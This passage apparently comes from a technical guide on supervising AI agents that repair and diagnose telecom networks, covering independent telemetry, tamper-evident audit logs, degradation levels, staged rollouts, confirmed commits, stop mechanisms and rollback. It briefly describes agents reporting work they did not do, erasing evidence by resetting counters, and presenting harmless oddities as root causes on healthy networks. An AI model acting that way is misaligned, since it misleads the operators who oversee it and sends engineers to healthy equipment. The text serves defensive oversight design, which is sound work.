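According to Kaddour and colleagues, Barkan and colleagues (2025) also found that models were systematically overconfident when predicting their own success at coding. *Uncertainty Decomposition for Clarification Seeking in LLM Agents* (2026) found that GPT-5.1's confidence exceeded its success on all five benchmarks, with average gaps of 24 to 66 percentage points. Newer models may do better, and none of these tasks involved routers, so an operator should measure its own agent's calibration before setting a threshold. *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* (2026), a broader review,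 calls the evidence on language models' calibration mixed. It also cites a proof that even a well-calibrated model must sometimes invent facts that appear only once in its training data. A carrier's port names are probably rarer still, so the agent should look them up however confident it is.

### Telemetry that the agent doesn't write

If neither the agent's reasons nor its confidence can show that a change worked, the supervisor has to check the network directly. The measurements must come from a source that the agent can't edit or select. A separate collector that monitors all three paths would show path B dropping packets even if the agent checked only path A. In the provisioning trace, a test between equipment at the two offices would find a fault that the agent's test between the routers could not.

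Smith and Palin require fresh measurements after every repair, and they describe how an agent's check can miss a fault that persists. To avoid repeated alerts, their agent by default doesn't raise the same alarm again for 300 seconds. If it looks for alarms one minute after a repair, it may therefore find none. The check after a repair has to ignore this quiet period. But in their design the agent still performs the check, so an error in its software could affect both the repair and the check.

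Seemingly harmless actions can also destroy evidence. Smith and Palin rate clearing a counter as low risk, but an agent that resets A's error count erases the sign of the original fault and makes the link look healthy. The supervision system should keep its own copies of the counters, and the agent's account should not have permission to change what devices report or where they send it.

Supervisors can also compare the trace with the routers' logs. Because the agent has its own account, every change logged under that account should match a span in the trace. A logged change with no matching span means that the trace is incomplete or that someone else is using the account. If the trace records a change that the logs don't show, the agent may have reported work it didn't do.

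### The audit log and the degradation levels

For each repair, Smith and Palin want a permanent record of the alarm that triggered it, everything sent to and received from the model, and the state of the device before and after. The record must also give the outcome and show whether the agent acted alone or with a person's approval. They also want detection decisions recorded, including why the agent didn't raise an alarm, and suggest keeping records for at least a year.

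No log is completely safe from alteration, but an operator can make tampering obvious. Each entry can include a fingerprint of the previous one, so that editing an old entry breaks every link after it. Someone with full control of the machine could still recompute the whole chain, so the operator should immediately send a copy of each entry to a system that the agent can't reach. Smith and Palin likewise advise implementers to consider forwarding records to an outside log.

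Their rule that an agent must stop making repairs when it can't reach anyone belongs to a set of degradation levels, which reduce what the agent may do as parts of it fail:

| Level | What has failed | What the agent may still do |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Nothing | Make repairs within its limits |
| 1 | Connection to the AI model | Monitor, detect faults and send alerts |
| 2 | Notifications to people | Monitor, detect faults and keep its log |
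| 3 | Storage for the audit log | Keep a local log only |
| 4 | Collection of telemetry | Shut down safely |

An agent may therefore make repairs only if it can consult its model, notify people, write its log and read the network. This rule is much stricter than the usual practice in tracing software, which is to drop records that can't be delivered and let the program carry on. If an operator relied on traces alone, an agent could change routers without leaving a record. The software that applies changes should wait for the log to confirm the entry before it applies the change.

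The levels have weaknesses too. At Level 3 the agent stops detecting faults, so a full disk could leave a device unwatched unless the operator keeps conventional monitoring running. The agent also assesses its own health, and may not detect when that assessment fails. The supervision system can cover this by checking for a signal from the agent every 30 seconds, say, and withdrawing its write access if the signal stops. Alerts may also go unread even when the notification channel works, for example if a ticket system accepts them all night while nobody is watching the queue.

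### Tracing responsibility across agents and vendors

Suppose port 4 in the provisioning trace belonged to a hospital, whose connection failed at step 1.8. The carrier's inventory wrongly listed port 3 as free. One vendor's agent, running on another company's model, guessed that port 4 was available. A second vendor's agent may have written a diff that was easy to redirect, and the carrier's software then applied a change that nobody had approved. The trace gives the order of events, but several parties could have prevented the harm.

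Under OBS-4, the log would show whether a failure came from a misread request, a fault in the model's reasoning or a fault in a tool. In this case the trace points to the guess at step 1.7 and the missing check at step 1.8. It can't rule out that the second agent contributed, because that agent sent no child spans. Wu and colleagues warn that a typical agent depends on separate suppliers for its model, hosting, framework and tools, and that operators find it hard to enforce accountability across them, both technically and by contract.

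OpenTelemetry cautions that the model provider recorded in a trace may not be the real one, since several companies offer models through the same interface. Investigators can't settle the matter by rerunning the job, because the model may answer differently the second time. They need the original messages and the exact versions of the agent and model.

A carrier can get most of this by writing it into its contracts before an agent goes live. The contracts would require each vendor to pass on the run's identifier, supply trace spans for its agent's model and tool calls, and announce model changes in advance. A vendor may refuse to reveal its instructions to the model, but it can still record which data its agent read and which changes it requested. If it won't, the carrier could limit the vendor's agent to drafting diffs and check each one as it would a diff from an untrusted source.

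## Checking an agent's diagnosis during an incident

In March 2026 Amazon said that an incident in its online shop had involved an engineer who followed "inaccurate advice that an agent inferred from an outdated internal wiki" (quoted in Roytburg, 2026, *Amazon puts humans further back in the loop*). Amazon has since changed "an agent" to "an AI tool" in its statement. In both versions, the software only gave advice and the engineer acted on it.

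Roytburg, citing the Financial Times, reports that Amazon's online store had four high-severity incidents in a single week, one of which kept customers from checking out for six hours. According to Tom's Hardware, senior vice president Dave Treadwell told staff that AI-assisted changes would now need approval from senior engineers. In documents obtained by CNBC, he admitted that safeguards for generative AI were not fully established and promised "controlled friction" for the most critical parts of the store. *'Proceed with caution'* (Rogelberg, 2026) describes the meeting about the outages as mandatory.

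Amazon calls the meeting routine and denies that it introduced any new approval requirement. It describes the cause of the wiki incident as "unrelated to AI", which is hard to reconcile with its own account that the bad advice came from an AI tool. Its other explanation, that its systems let the mistake spread too far, is more convincing. The press reports don't connect the wiki advice to the six-hour failure, which Amazon attributed to a faulty code deployment. Amazon hasn't published the advice, so outsiders can't tell whether it was a diagnosis or an instruction. A diagnosis agent with read-only access could still cause harm in the same way, by giving bad advice.

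### How an agent reaches a diagnosis

An agent usually starts with the ticket, then gathers alarms, logs and a list of recent changes. It uses these to form hypotheses about the cause, then runs queries to choose between them. Bilal and colleagues want it to use a few "discriminating" queries, whose answers differ depending on which hypothesis is true.

Suppose customers complain of slow connections over path A. The agent considers three causes: a failing optical part, a faulty line card (a circuit board that holds several of the router's ports), and short bursts of traffic that overload the link.

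| Query | Failing optical part | Faulty line card | Traffic bursts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is A losing packets? | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Is the light arriving on A weak? | Yes | No | No |
| Are other ports on the same card losing packets? | No | Yes | No |
| Does the loss stop when there is little traffic? | No | No | Yes |

The first query's result doesn't show which cause is responsible, but an agent could cite it in support of any of them. "Confirmed packet loss on A" sounds like evidence for a failing optical part, and a tired engineer may accept it. The carrier might then send a technician to replace a good part while the faulty card keeps dropping packets. If the agent blames traffic bursts instead, an engineer may move traffic to path B and overload it.

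People find diagnosis hard too. *Towards LLM-Based Failure Localization in Production-Scale Networks* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) includes the log of an incident at Alibaba Cloud. Heavy packet loss began in a data centre at 01:08:08. Within a few minutes, links between core routers were going up and down, and a router called B2 had stopped answering test packets. The engineers first suspected a service update, which they ruled out at 01:18. They settled on B2 at 01:26:47, traced it to check that a neighbour wasn't causing its symptoms, and had confirmation 88 seconds later. They finished isolating B2 at 01:30:28, 22 minutes after the first alert.

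B2 had set off five kinds of alert and its neighbour B3 had set off four, so it would have been easy to choose the wrong router. Isolating B3 would probably have removed a working router and left the broken one in service. Wang and colleagues say that repairing the wrong device is usually tolerable. That may be true in a data centre with many spare paths, but it is less likely to be true in a rural network with two.

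### What the benchmarks ask

The best-known tests of diagnosis agents use cloud software rather than routers. Microsoft's AIOpsLab and IBM's ITBench create faults in running test systems, and agents must find and repair the faults. In OpenRCA, agents use recorded telemetry to identify which component failed, when and why. When OpenRCA appeared in 2025, its best agent solved about 11 per cent of the cases. The models tested are now several generations old, so this result does not show how well agents available today would perform.

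NIKA was the largest public collection of network incidents in late 2025. It contains hundreds of incidents in five types of network, covering 54 kinds of problem (Jiang, 2025, *A Network Arena for Benchmarking AI Agents on Network Troubleshooting*). On these incidents, larger models were better at noticing that something was wrong, but they still struggled to find the faulty device and name the cause.

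By August 2026, three agents had scored close to the maximum on a related test, *FaulT-Bench*, when the trouble ticket accurately described a real fault (Tseng, Bogahawatta and colleagues, 2026). The agents were Claude Code and two research agents, SADE and ReAct. The test has 200 scenarios on eight emulated networks, five of them adapted from practice labs that network engineers had published. In each scenario, the agent receives a ticket and an overview of the network, investigates with NIKA's tools and writes its diagnosis in prose. A language model then scores the outcome, the suggested repair and the reasoning.

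The two results aren't directly comparable, because NIKA's agents start without a ticket, and an accurate ticket helps considerably. Still, operators should no longer assume that agents can't find ordinary faults in small networks.

Misleading tickets about real faults had little effect on the agents' average accuracy. In 24 scenarios the ticket blamed a healthy device, and in another 24 it gave the wrong cause. Compared with accurate tickets, average accuracy was 2.5 percentage points higher in the first group and 2.1 points lower in the second. The agents evidently checked the network instead of relying on the customer's account.

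### Tickets about faults that don't exist

The agents did much worse when nothing was wrong. In 72 scenarios, Tseng and colleagues left the network healthy and wrote a ticket about an imaginary fault. In one ticket, users complain that their gateway, the router that connects them to other networks, "drops out for a few seconds at random", but the gateway answers every test packet. SADE diagnosed a fault in 24 per cent of the healthy networks and Claude Code in 11 per cent. The agents tended to keep probing until they found some harmless oddity, then presented it as the root cause.

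These rates matter more when real faults are rare. Suppose that 80 of every 100 tickets have causes outside the carrier's network, such as the customer's own Wi-Fi. At SADE's rate, an agent would report about 19 faults that don't exist. Even if it found all 20 real ones, almost half of its diagnoses would send engineers to healthy equipment. At Claude Code's rate, the share would be about 30 per cent.

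The researchers also rewrote each of the 72 tickets in the voices of five imaginary customers, varying how certain they sounded and how much checkable detail they gave. Wording alone changed accuracy by up to 14.5 percentage points. Confident but mistaken customers caused little trouble, whereas vague tickets led to many more errors. Operators can easily respond by using the ticket form to collect an address, a device and a time before the agent starts.

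Earlier tests couldn't show whether an agent would report a fault in a healthy network. NIKA includes a fault in every incident, so an agent never earns a point for answering that nothing is wrong. Tuning an agent on such tests doesn't teach it to give that answer.

### What the tests leave out

In FaulT-Bench, tickets can be false but the measurements are accurate. On a live network, measurements can also be wrong or misleading because a counter is stuck, a monitoring system has stopped collecting, or an attacker has planted text in a log. Bilal and colleagues list compromised evidence of this kind among the threats to operations agents. An agent that handles false customer reports well may still accept false data from a router.

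The networks are also small. The largest in FaulT-Bench has 32 devices, while a single incident at Alibaba can produce alerts on hundreds of devices and more than a gigabyte of alert data. Emulated routers run open-source software, and the researchers had to translate the original Cisco configurations for it. An agent's score therefore doesn't measure how well it handles the quirks of a particular vendor's equipment.

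The test also lacks time pressure and real consequences. No customers lose service while the agent works, and no colleague changes the evidence by restarting something. FaulT-Bench scores the repair as a written recommendation, so a repair that sounds right but would overload path B could score well.

### BiAn at Alibaba

The most detailed evidence from a live network comes from Alibaba's BiAn, which Wang and colleagues had run for ten months when they published their results. In a typical week, fixed rules repair about 2,377 anomalies, and another 202 incidents go to people, who use BiAn to help diagnose them. The monitoring system first selects about six suspicious devices. Language models then summarise each device's alerts and examine them according to the engineers' written procedures. A further stage adds the map of the network and the order of events. In one incident, three devices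 seemed about equally likely to be the cause until the timeline showed that one had raised its alerts first.

BiAn gives engineers a ranked list of devices with explanations, and they decide what to do. According to Wang and colleagues, it cut the time needed to find the cause by 20.5 per cent overall and by 55.2 per cent in high-risk incidents. They also tested it on 357 past incidents against one of Alibaba's existing tools, which simply picks the device with the most alerts:

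| Where the faulty device appeared | BiAn | Device with the most alerts |
|---|---|---|
| First place | 95.5% | 86.3% |
| First two places | 98.6% | 88.9% |
| First three places | 99.3% | 93.0% |

In high-risk incidents, BiAn's first choice was right less than 90 per cent of the time, because many things were going wrong at once and the alerts were noisier. These were the incidents where it was least accurate and engineers had the most reason to check its answer, but also where it saved the most time.

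The ranking makes checking easier. If the 95.5 per cent accuracy held for all 202 weekly incidents, the first choice would be wrong about nine times a week, but the faulty device would be outside the top three only once or twice. An engineer who checks the top three devices instead of only the first would catch most of the mistakes.

These are Alibaba's own figures for its own system. Engineers had agreed afterwards on the faulty device in all 357 cases, so the sample leaves out unexplained incidents. BiAn also has an easier job than the agents in FaulT-Bench, because it ranks a short list of devices and doesn't have to decide whether there is a fault. It follows a fixed sequence of steps, which makes it more predictable than an agent that chooses its own queries. That design seems to matter more than the choice of model, since five models from different companies all ranked the right device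 first between 93 and 96 per cent of the time.

When Wang and colleagues replayed the incident with router B2, BiAn ranked B2 first within 28 seconds. The engineers had taken 22 minutes, but comparing the two times overstates BiAn's advantage, because the engineers' time includes isolating the router and some of the alerts arrived minutes after the incident began. BiAn ranked B3 second, with three anomalies to B2's four, so a careful engineer would still have traced B2 before isolating it.

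Other companies use similar tools, though less evidence about them has been published. *LogPilot*, a system for diagnosing alerts in online services, runs in production, where it takes less than a minute and costs about seven cents per alert. On alerts from Volcano Engine, ByteDance's cloud business, it located the exact cause 55 per cent more often than earlier methods did. An operator can't work out how often LogPilot is right from this figure without knowing how accurate the earlier methods were.

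### What one more check is worth

Suppose an agent's diagnoses are right 60 per cent of the time. The supervisor can run one more query, which comes back positive in 90 per cent of cases when the diagnosis is right and in 20 per cent when it is wrong. Over 100 incidents, the results would be:

| | Query positive | Query negative | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diagnosis right | 54 | 6 | 60 |
| Diagnosis wrong | 8 | 32 | 40 |
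| Total | 62 | 38 | 100 |

A positive result raises the probability that the diagnosis is right to 54 out of 62, or about 87 per cent. A negative result lowers it to 6 out of 38, or about 16 per cent. An engineer who acts only after a positive result would act on 8 wrong diagnoses instead of 40.

The check takes time, and it sometimes rejects a correct diagnosis. If a fault costs $200 a minute, as assumed earlier, a two-minute query costs $400 per incident, or $40,000 over 100 incidents. If each of the six wrongly rejected diagnoses prolongs the fault by another 15 minutes, that adds $18,000. The check prevents 32 wrong repairs, so it saves money if a wrong repair costs more than about $1,800. A wrong session reset cost $50,000 in the earlier example. Alibaba's engineers took 88 seconds to confirm that B2 was at fault, less than the two minutes assumed here.

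A query helps a supervisor check a diagnosis only if it separates right diagnoses from wrong ones. If a query came back positive in 90 per cent of cases when the diagnosis was right and in 85 per cent when it was wrong, a positive result would raise confidence in the diagnosis from 60 to only 61 per cent. "Is A losing packets?" is such a query. An agent can run ten queries like this and produce a long, impressive report that leaves the supervisor knowing little more.

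A second good query adds less confidence if it depends on the same source as the first. Two positive results from independent sources would raise confidence to about 97 per cent, but if both queries read the same faulty counter, confidence stays at 87 per cent. The supervisor should therefore ask for the second reading from another device or from a test that sends real packets.

The starting figure of 60 per cent has to come from the operator's records of how earlier diagnoses turned out, not from the agent's own estimate, because agents tend to be overconfident about their work. The operator should also keep a separate record for each kind of fault, since an agent may be right nearly always about cut cables but only half the time about routing faults.

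### What to demand from a diagnosis

A supervisor can ask the agent to deliver every diagnosis in a fixed form. For path A, the report might look like this:

| Item | Example |
|---|---|
| Favoured cause | Failing optical part on A |
| Evidence for it | Arriving light weakened at 09:05 and packet loss began at 09:10 |
| Evidence against it | A technician replaced this part two months ago; another port on the same card also lost packets at 09:20 |
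| Competing causes | Faulty line card, still possible; traffic bursts, ruled out because the loss continues when there is little traffic |
| Query that would separate them | Read the error counters of every port on the card for two minutes |
| Documents used | Repair guide, last edited in February 2024; replacement ticket, two months old |
| Limit | 20 queries or five minutes, whichever comes first |

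The evidence against the favoured cause is the most useful line here. It shows that the line card is still a serious candidate, and two minutes of reading counters could prevent a wasted trip. Agents sometimes leave this line empty or fill it with something trivial. The supervisor should treat an empty line as a sign that the agent hasn't looked, and can check the trajectory record for any query that could have counted against the agent's theory.

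The list of competing causes should always include "no fault in our network". FaulT-Bench suggests that agents tend not to reach this conclusion unprompted, so the form has to make it an acceptable answer. An agent that gives this answer should list what it tested, because finding no fault is weak evidence if it checked only one router.

Amazon's incident shows why the agent's report needs the source and age of each document. Zhang and colleagues likewise say that a network control system needs knowledge about uncertainty and freshness. Ordinary software should fill in the dates from the document store, since a language model may invent them. A date can warn of a problem but can't establish whether a document is correct, because a ten-year-old page about cable colours may still be right, and a page with obsolete instructions may have been edited yesterday to fix a spelling mistake. When a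 document describes something the agent can look up, such as which port is the spare, the agent should look it up and report any difference.

The limit on the agent's search prevents the behaviour that Tseng and colleagues observed, in which an agent with no good explanation keeps searching until it finds a bad one. The limit should be a fixed number of queries or minutes, not a level of confidence, and the right number depends on the service. At Alibaba, engineers often take more than ten minutes to find a cause, which is longer than the company's service agreements allow. An agent that searched for ten minutes before stopping would leave them no time to find the cause within those agreements. When the agent stops, it should tell the engineers which causes it has ruled out so that they don't repeat the work.

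### People stay close to the first answer

Even a well-made report can mislead its reader by putting one cause at the top. People start from the first answer they receive and adjust it too little, which psychologists call anchoring. In a 1974 experiment, Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman spun a wheel of numbers in front of volunteers, then asked them what percentage of the United Nations' members were African countries. The median guess was 25 per cent when the wheel stopped at 10 and 45 per cent when it stopped at 65.

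Engineers anchor on early explanations even without an AI agent, as those at Rogers did when they concentrated first on the routers that had crashed. An agent can make this worse by giving everyone on the call the same initial diagnosis in the first minute. It could also help by suggesting a cause that nobody had thought of.

Having approvers commit to an answer before seeing the machine's, as suggested earlier, has a drawback. Riccardo Fogliato and colleagues tested this in 2022 with 19 veterinary radiologists who read X-rays with an AI tool. Some saw the tool's findings from the start, while others first had to record a provisional answer. The second group agreed with the tool less often, whether it was right or wrong. When they disagreed with it, they were also less likely to want a colleague's opinion. They had apparently become attached to their own first answers. Recording a provisional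 answer didn't slow them down overall, which is encouraging for anyone who wants to try it during an outage.

The study was small, and an X-ray, unlike a live incident, doesn't change while someone looks at it. But the results suggest that an operator shouldn't rely on one engineer to hold both views at once. If two engineers are on call, one can start from the agent's report and the other from the alarms, and they can compare conclusions after five minutes. An engineer working alone could write down one suspected cause before opening the report, then run the query that best distinguishes between that cause and the agent's.

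Wang and colleagues found that asking BiAn to explain its ranking made its scores more decisive but didn't make the ranking more accurate. In their illustration, scores of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 for three devices became 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1. An engineer who saw the second set would have less reason to check the other two devices, even though the evidence was the same. The operator could show the ranking without the scores, or replace them with how often the first choice has been right in similar incidents.

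## Releasing a change in stages, stopping the agent and undoing its actions

Some harmful changes get past tests, approvals and careful diagnosis. Operators can limit the damage by releasing a change in stages, stopping the agent when something looks wrong, and restoring the earlier state. They have to prepare these measures before the agent starts work, because a bad change may leave them little time to respond or no access to the network.

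### Moving path A's traffic in tenths

In a staged rollout, software applies a change to a small part of the network, measures the effect, and continues only if the measurements stay within set limits. In the three-path example, the supervision system could move path A's 70 Gb/s of traffic to path B one tenth at a time and stop before any step that would take B above 90 Gb/s.

| Share of A's traffic moved | Gb/s on A | Gb/s on B | B after the next step | Decision |
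|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 70 | 60 | 67 | Continue |
| 10% | 63 | 67 | 74 | Continue |
| 20% | 56 | 74 | 81 | Continue |
| 30% | 49 | 81 | 88 | Continue |
| 40% | 42 | 88 | 95 | Halt |

B never drops a packet, whereas moving all of A's traffic at once would have raised B's load to 130 Gb/s. The supervisor could then send more of A's traffic to path C, which carries 50 Gb/s. Moving another five tenths would bring C to 85 Gb/s, but moving six would bring it to 92 Gb/s, which is over the same limit, so the last tenth has to stay on A.

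An agent can't move traffic gradually from path A to path B by raising A's routing cost in small steps. The traffic stays on A until the two paths have equal costs. Many routers then split it evenly, and one more increase moves all of it to B. The operator needs a finer control, such as moving a few destinations at a time.

A tenth of the destinations may carry much more than a tenth of the traffic. If the third group carried 21 Gb/s instead of 7, B's load would jump from 74 to 95 Gb/s in one step. The system should therefore measure each group's traffic beforehand and B's load after every step. Leaving the change halted partway for long is also unsafe, because B would be overloaded if its traffic grew by another 14 per cent in the evening.

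### Which part goes first, and how long to wait

Bilal and colleagues describe a rollout that starts with a canary, the small part of the network that receives the change first, and continues with an expansion and then a full rollout. They want the checks for reachability, isolation and loops to pass in every phase.

When a change will go to many routers, a good canary is a router that site staff can reach quickly and whose customers have another path. The quietest router is often a poor choice, because it may lack the traffic or hardware that triggers the fault. If a fault affects one router in 100, a first stage of 10 routers has only a 10 per cent chance of including an affected one. The chance rises to 63 per cent with 100 routers and 95 per cent with 300. A clean first stage is therefore good evidence only against faults that affect most devices.

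The supervision system should measure the changed routers, their neighbours and some test traffic between customers' sites. It can compare the results with those from similar unchanged routers, so that the usual morning rise in traffic isn't mistaken for a fault. If a measurement is missing, the rollout should halt.

Each wait must be long enough to reveal the slowest effect that the operator hopes to catch. If software reads a counter every five minutes, the wait must cover at least two readings, and an overload may appear only at the evening peak. Rogers' core routers started failing within two minutes of the bad change, but the defect in Microsoft's gateway servers went unnoticed from July to November, which is longer than any practical wait.

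Making a change in small stages also doesn't limit how far its effects spread. At Rogers, deleting a filter at the edge of the core was enough to flood the core. A staged rollout therefore can't replace testing the change beforehand.

### Changes that expire unless someone confirms them

Enns (2011), in *NETCONF Protocol*, the standard also known as RFC 6241, defines an optional safeguard called confirmed commit. The name is confusing, because a "confirmed" commit is one that still needs confirmation, as a correction in the RFC Editor's *RFC Errata* (2013) explains. It would work like this if the supervision system applied the agent's change:

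1. The system locks the configuration so that nobody else can edit it, and saves a copy.
2. It loads the new lines into the candidate configuration and asks the router to check them.
3. It sends a confirmed commit. The change takes effect and the router starts a timer, set to 600 seconds by default.
4. It tests the network, for example by sending packets and comparing routing tables.
5. If the tests pass, it sends a second commit, which makes the change permanent, and releases the lock.
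6. If no second commit arrives before the timer runs out, the router restores its old configuration.

The router can undo a change without a connection to anyone. If the change cuts the operators off, they can't confirm it, so the router undoes it. Juniper Networks' *Commit the Candidate Configuration Only After Confirmation Using NETCONF* describes how the company's own routers restore lost access this way. The router also restores the old configuration if the session that made the change ends for any reason, and a supervisor who sees trouble can cancel the commit without waiting.

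This might have helped Rogers, whose staff couldn't reach the routers. If the deletion had still been awaiting confirmation, the router would have restored the filter at 4:53 a.m., ten minutes after it was removed. Some core routers had already failed by then and might still have needed a restart.

The supervision system should send both commits itself, because an agent that looks only at path A would confirm the change that overloads path B. Normally the second commit must come from the same session as the first. An option called "persist" attaches a token to the change and lets any session with the token confirm it, which is useful if the first session might drop. But the change then remains after that session ends, so disconnecting the agent no longer undoes it. The standard and the proposed correction differ on whether such a change survives a restart, so operators should test this on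 their own routers.

The timer should be long enough for the routers to recompute their paths and the tests to finish, but an overloaded path B would drop 30 Gb/s until the timer expired. Enns uses 120 seconds in an example. Each further confirmed commit restarts the timer, and if the timer expires, the router returns to its state before the first of these commits. If each 10 per cent step in the rollout above were a confirmed commit on one router, a lost connection at 40 per cent would return all the traffic to path A.

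Restoring a configuration can erase someone else's work. If an engineer adds a customer's filter four minutes after the agent's change and the timer then runs out, the restoration may remove the filter too. Enns strongly recommends the lock for this reason.

A timer on one router also can't keep two routers consistent. Enns distinguishes changes that may fail on some devices, such as adding a time server, from changes that must succeed on all devices or none, such as setting up a private network between offices. For the second kind, he recommends locking, changing and testing all the devices in parallel before making any change permanent. He calls a complete guarantee across devices "prohibitively expensive". If the final confirmation reaches only the first router, the second goes back to its old settings and the service is half configured.

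### Pausing, stopping and withdrawing access

A supervisor who wants to halt an agent has three main choices:

| Action | What happens to the agent | What happens to its changes | When to use it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pause | It stops acting but keeps its plan and working memory | They stay as they are | A person wants to examine a doubtful step |
| Hard stop | Its run ends | They stay, or the supervisor orders an immediate rollback | The agent is making the network unstable |
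| Withdrawal of write access | It can still read and reason, but routers refuse its changes | They stay as they are | Its diagnosis is still useful, or it doesn't respond |

In ICON requirement INT-1, Ma and colleagues call for a pause and a hard stop with or without rollback. Smith and Palin also require an emergency stop and a pause that halts repairs while monitoring and alerts continue. If one mechanism fails, the other must still work, and the agent must not delay a stop or ask the supervisor to confirm it.

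Current tools offer much less, according to Wu and colleagues. To stop an agent, companies mostly end its process, revoke its key, suspend its account or block its traffic. Ending the process saves no state and leaves no trace, and operators can't limit it to one kind of action. Some software for building agents, such as LangGraph, can pause and resume a run, but only through its own code, which an outside supervision system can't reach.

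Stopping the agent doesn't recall the commands it has already sent. Disabling its account may leave open connections working, so the supervision system has to close those too. NETCONF's "kill-session" command does this, aborting whatever the session is doing and releasing its locks. It restores the old configuration only if a confirmed commit is still awaiting confirmation. Otherwise the agent's changes remain, so using confirmed commits makes stopping the agent this way much safer.

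A stop order shouldn't depend on the model responding to a message, because the model might be stuck or might finish the job first. INT-1 therefore requires a pause or stop to work whatever the model is doing, through an out-of-band signal if necessary. The signal also shouldn't cross the network that the agent is changing, because the agent may have just broken the route to its own server. A separate management network helps, though Facebook's emergency access failed along with the rest of its network in 2021.

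Operators can add a protection that works without a stop signal. The supervision system gives the agent permission to make changes for 60 seconds at a time and keeps renewing it. If the two lose contact, the permission expires within 60 seconds, so an agent that makes one change every 10 seconds could make at most six more. The routers, or a gateway in front of them, have to check the expiry time because a faulty agent might ignore it.

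### Thirty-six changes in six minutes

Suppose an agent changes one router every 10 seconds and its changes are harmful from the start. The alarm appears after one minute, the on-call engineer opens it two minutes later, and she needs three more minutes to understand it and press stop. By then the agent has made 36 changes, and 20 such agents would have made 720.

| What stops the agent | Time to react | Changes made |
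|---|---|---|
| On-call engineer | 6 minutes | 36 |
| Engineer already watching the screen | 1 minute | 6 |
| Software that checks the network every 30 seconds | 30 seconds | 3 |
| Software that must approve each change after checking the last one | Before the next change | 1 |

Training might cut the engineer's six minutes to four, but the agent could still make 24 changes in that time. The operator could instead slow the agent down. Limiting it to two changes in six minutes would mean waiting three minutes between changes, and an update to 1,000 routers would then take 50 hours instead of less than three. For most large jobs, only an automatic halt keeps both the speed and the damage acceptable. The last row of the table assumes that harm shows up before the next change, so even with an automatic halt, the software has to leave enough time between changes for harm to appear.

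Operators will probably have to build this halt themselves, because Wu and colleagues find no existing mechanism that continuously compares an agent's behaviour with the operator's policies and triggers a proportionate response.

Automatic protection made the Facebook and AWS outages worse by withdrawing routes and removing working equipment. An automatic halt that only blocks further changes takes nothing out of service, so an operator can set it to trigger easily instead of leaving the decision to people. Automatic reversal needs more care, because a reversal is itself a change to the network.

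### How much to undo

ICON requirement INT-2 has three sizes of rollback. Ma and colleagues give an example of each:

| What the supervisor undoes | Example |
|---|---|
| A step | A script fails while an agent is adding a new device. The supervisor reverses the script but keeps the software the agent has downloaded. |
| A task | An agent fails to set up a service. The supervisor removes its settings from every device involved. |
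| A whole conversation | An agent carries out three tasks while investigating a fault, all based on a wrong idea. The supervisor reverses the changes from all three. |

Undoing more of the agent's actions removes more of its mistakes, but it also reverses older changes, which other people are more likely to have built on. The supervision system needs a record of which changes belong to which step, task and conversation. Without this record, the supervisor can only restore complete old configurations, which would also remove unrelated work.

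Smith and Palin require that, before any repair, the agent save enough of the target's state to restore it. If it can't, it must not make the repair. Afterwards it measures the target again. If the target is no better, or is worse in any way, the agent must restore the saved state and call a person. They set the rollback to trigger at the warning level, because waiting for a critical alarm would let avoidable damage build up. If an action can't be undone, the agent may take it only in response to a critical fault.

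This rule would not have protected path B, because the agent measures only path A, the target of its repair. The measurements need to cover every link to which the change could add traffic. If the agent is restricted to one device, the supervision system must provide them.

The second measurement is also difficult to time. An agent that measures too early may mistake convergence for failure and reverse a good repair, which makes the routers recompute their paths again. If the original fault then returns and the agent repeats the repair, the network never settles. Smith and Palin prevent some of this by forbidding the agent to retry after it has called a person, unless the person allows it, or the fault clears and later returns as a new one.

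Their ban on repairs during convergence serves the same purpose, but it could also block a reversal. For a change still on its timer, the reversal should probably take precedence, since the old configuration was working minutes earlier. A confirmed commit does this automatically, because the router restores the old configuration when the timer expires, even if the agent has frozen its repairs. A person should decide whether to reverse an older change during convergence.

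### Scoring how well an action can be undone

Some designs let the agent act alone only when software classifies the action as reversible. *SENTINEL-RL* (2026), which describes an agent for computer security teams, sorts countermeasures into reversible and irreversible and requires a person to authorise the irreversible ones. The agent also writes a script to reverse each action and attaches it to the ticket, where an analyst can run it with one click. The script may be wrong if the agent misunderstood the change, and it may no longer work if the network has changed since it was written.

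*Can AI Remediate Backend Failures Safely?* (2026) replaces the two groups with a score for each proposed action:

Rollback confidence = 1 − (B ÷ B_max) × (1 − r)

B is the action's estimated blast radius, B_max is the largest blast radius among the actions under consideration in the incident, and r describes how easily someone can undo that type of action. The values of r come from 30 hand-labelled recoveries and include 0.90 for restoring a configuration, 0.30 for shifting traffic and 0.10 for a restart. The software acts alone if the score is at least 0.6.

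The low value for shifting traffic is sensible, and if moving A's traffic has the largest blast radius of the actions under consideration, it scores 0.30 and goes to a person. But the formula measures each action's blast radius only relative to the others. If one possible traffic shift affects a million customers and another affects 500,000, the second scores 0.65 and goes ahead automatically. Restoring a configuration always scores at least 0.90, so the software would do it without human approval even on every core router at once. A fixed limit on blast radius would correct both problems.

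### When undoing makes things worse

Restoring an old configuration can cause an overload if traffic has moved since that configuration was in use. Suppose the staged rollout has stopped with 42 Gb/s on A, and another agent then moves C's 50 Gb/s to A so that engineers can service C. A now carries 92 Gb/s. If the supervisor undoes the rollout, 28 Gb/s returns from B and overloads A with a total of 120 Gb/s, although the restored configuration was safe an hour earlier. Rollbacks therefore need the same load test as any other change.

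Later changes may also depend on the one the supervisor wants to undo. For example, an agent might create a list of permitted addresses, which an engineer then uses on a customer's port. If the supervisor tries to delete the list while the port still refers to it, the router may refuse the deletion, block the customer's traffic or let all traffic through, depending on the equipment. Undoing the changes in reverse order avoids this, but it means undoing the engineer's work as well.

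Phones that have spent hours on another network may all return within seconds of a repair, and Rogers had to limit how fast they could register. Deleted data can't be restored unless somebody kept a copy, so *GoEX* (2024), an early proposal for undoing the actions of language models, suggests that the software save a local copy before each deletion. A router's saved configuration may still lack private keys, because many devices don't allow them to be exported.

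Stopping an agent halfway through a change can leave the network worse off than finishing the change or never starting it. In the earlier example of two routers that depended on each other's links, changing the wrong one first made packets circle between them. If a supervisor stops the agent at that point, the loop remains until somebody breaks it. The supervision system should order the steps so that every intermediate state is safe, or mark the points where it is safe to pause. An emergency stop may come at any moment, so the system needs a prepared way to roll back from each step.

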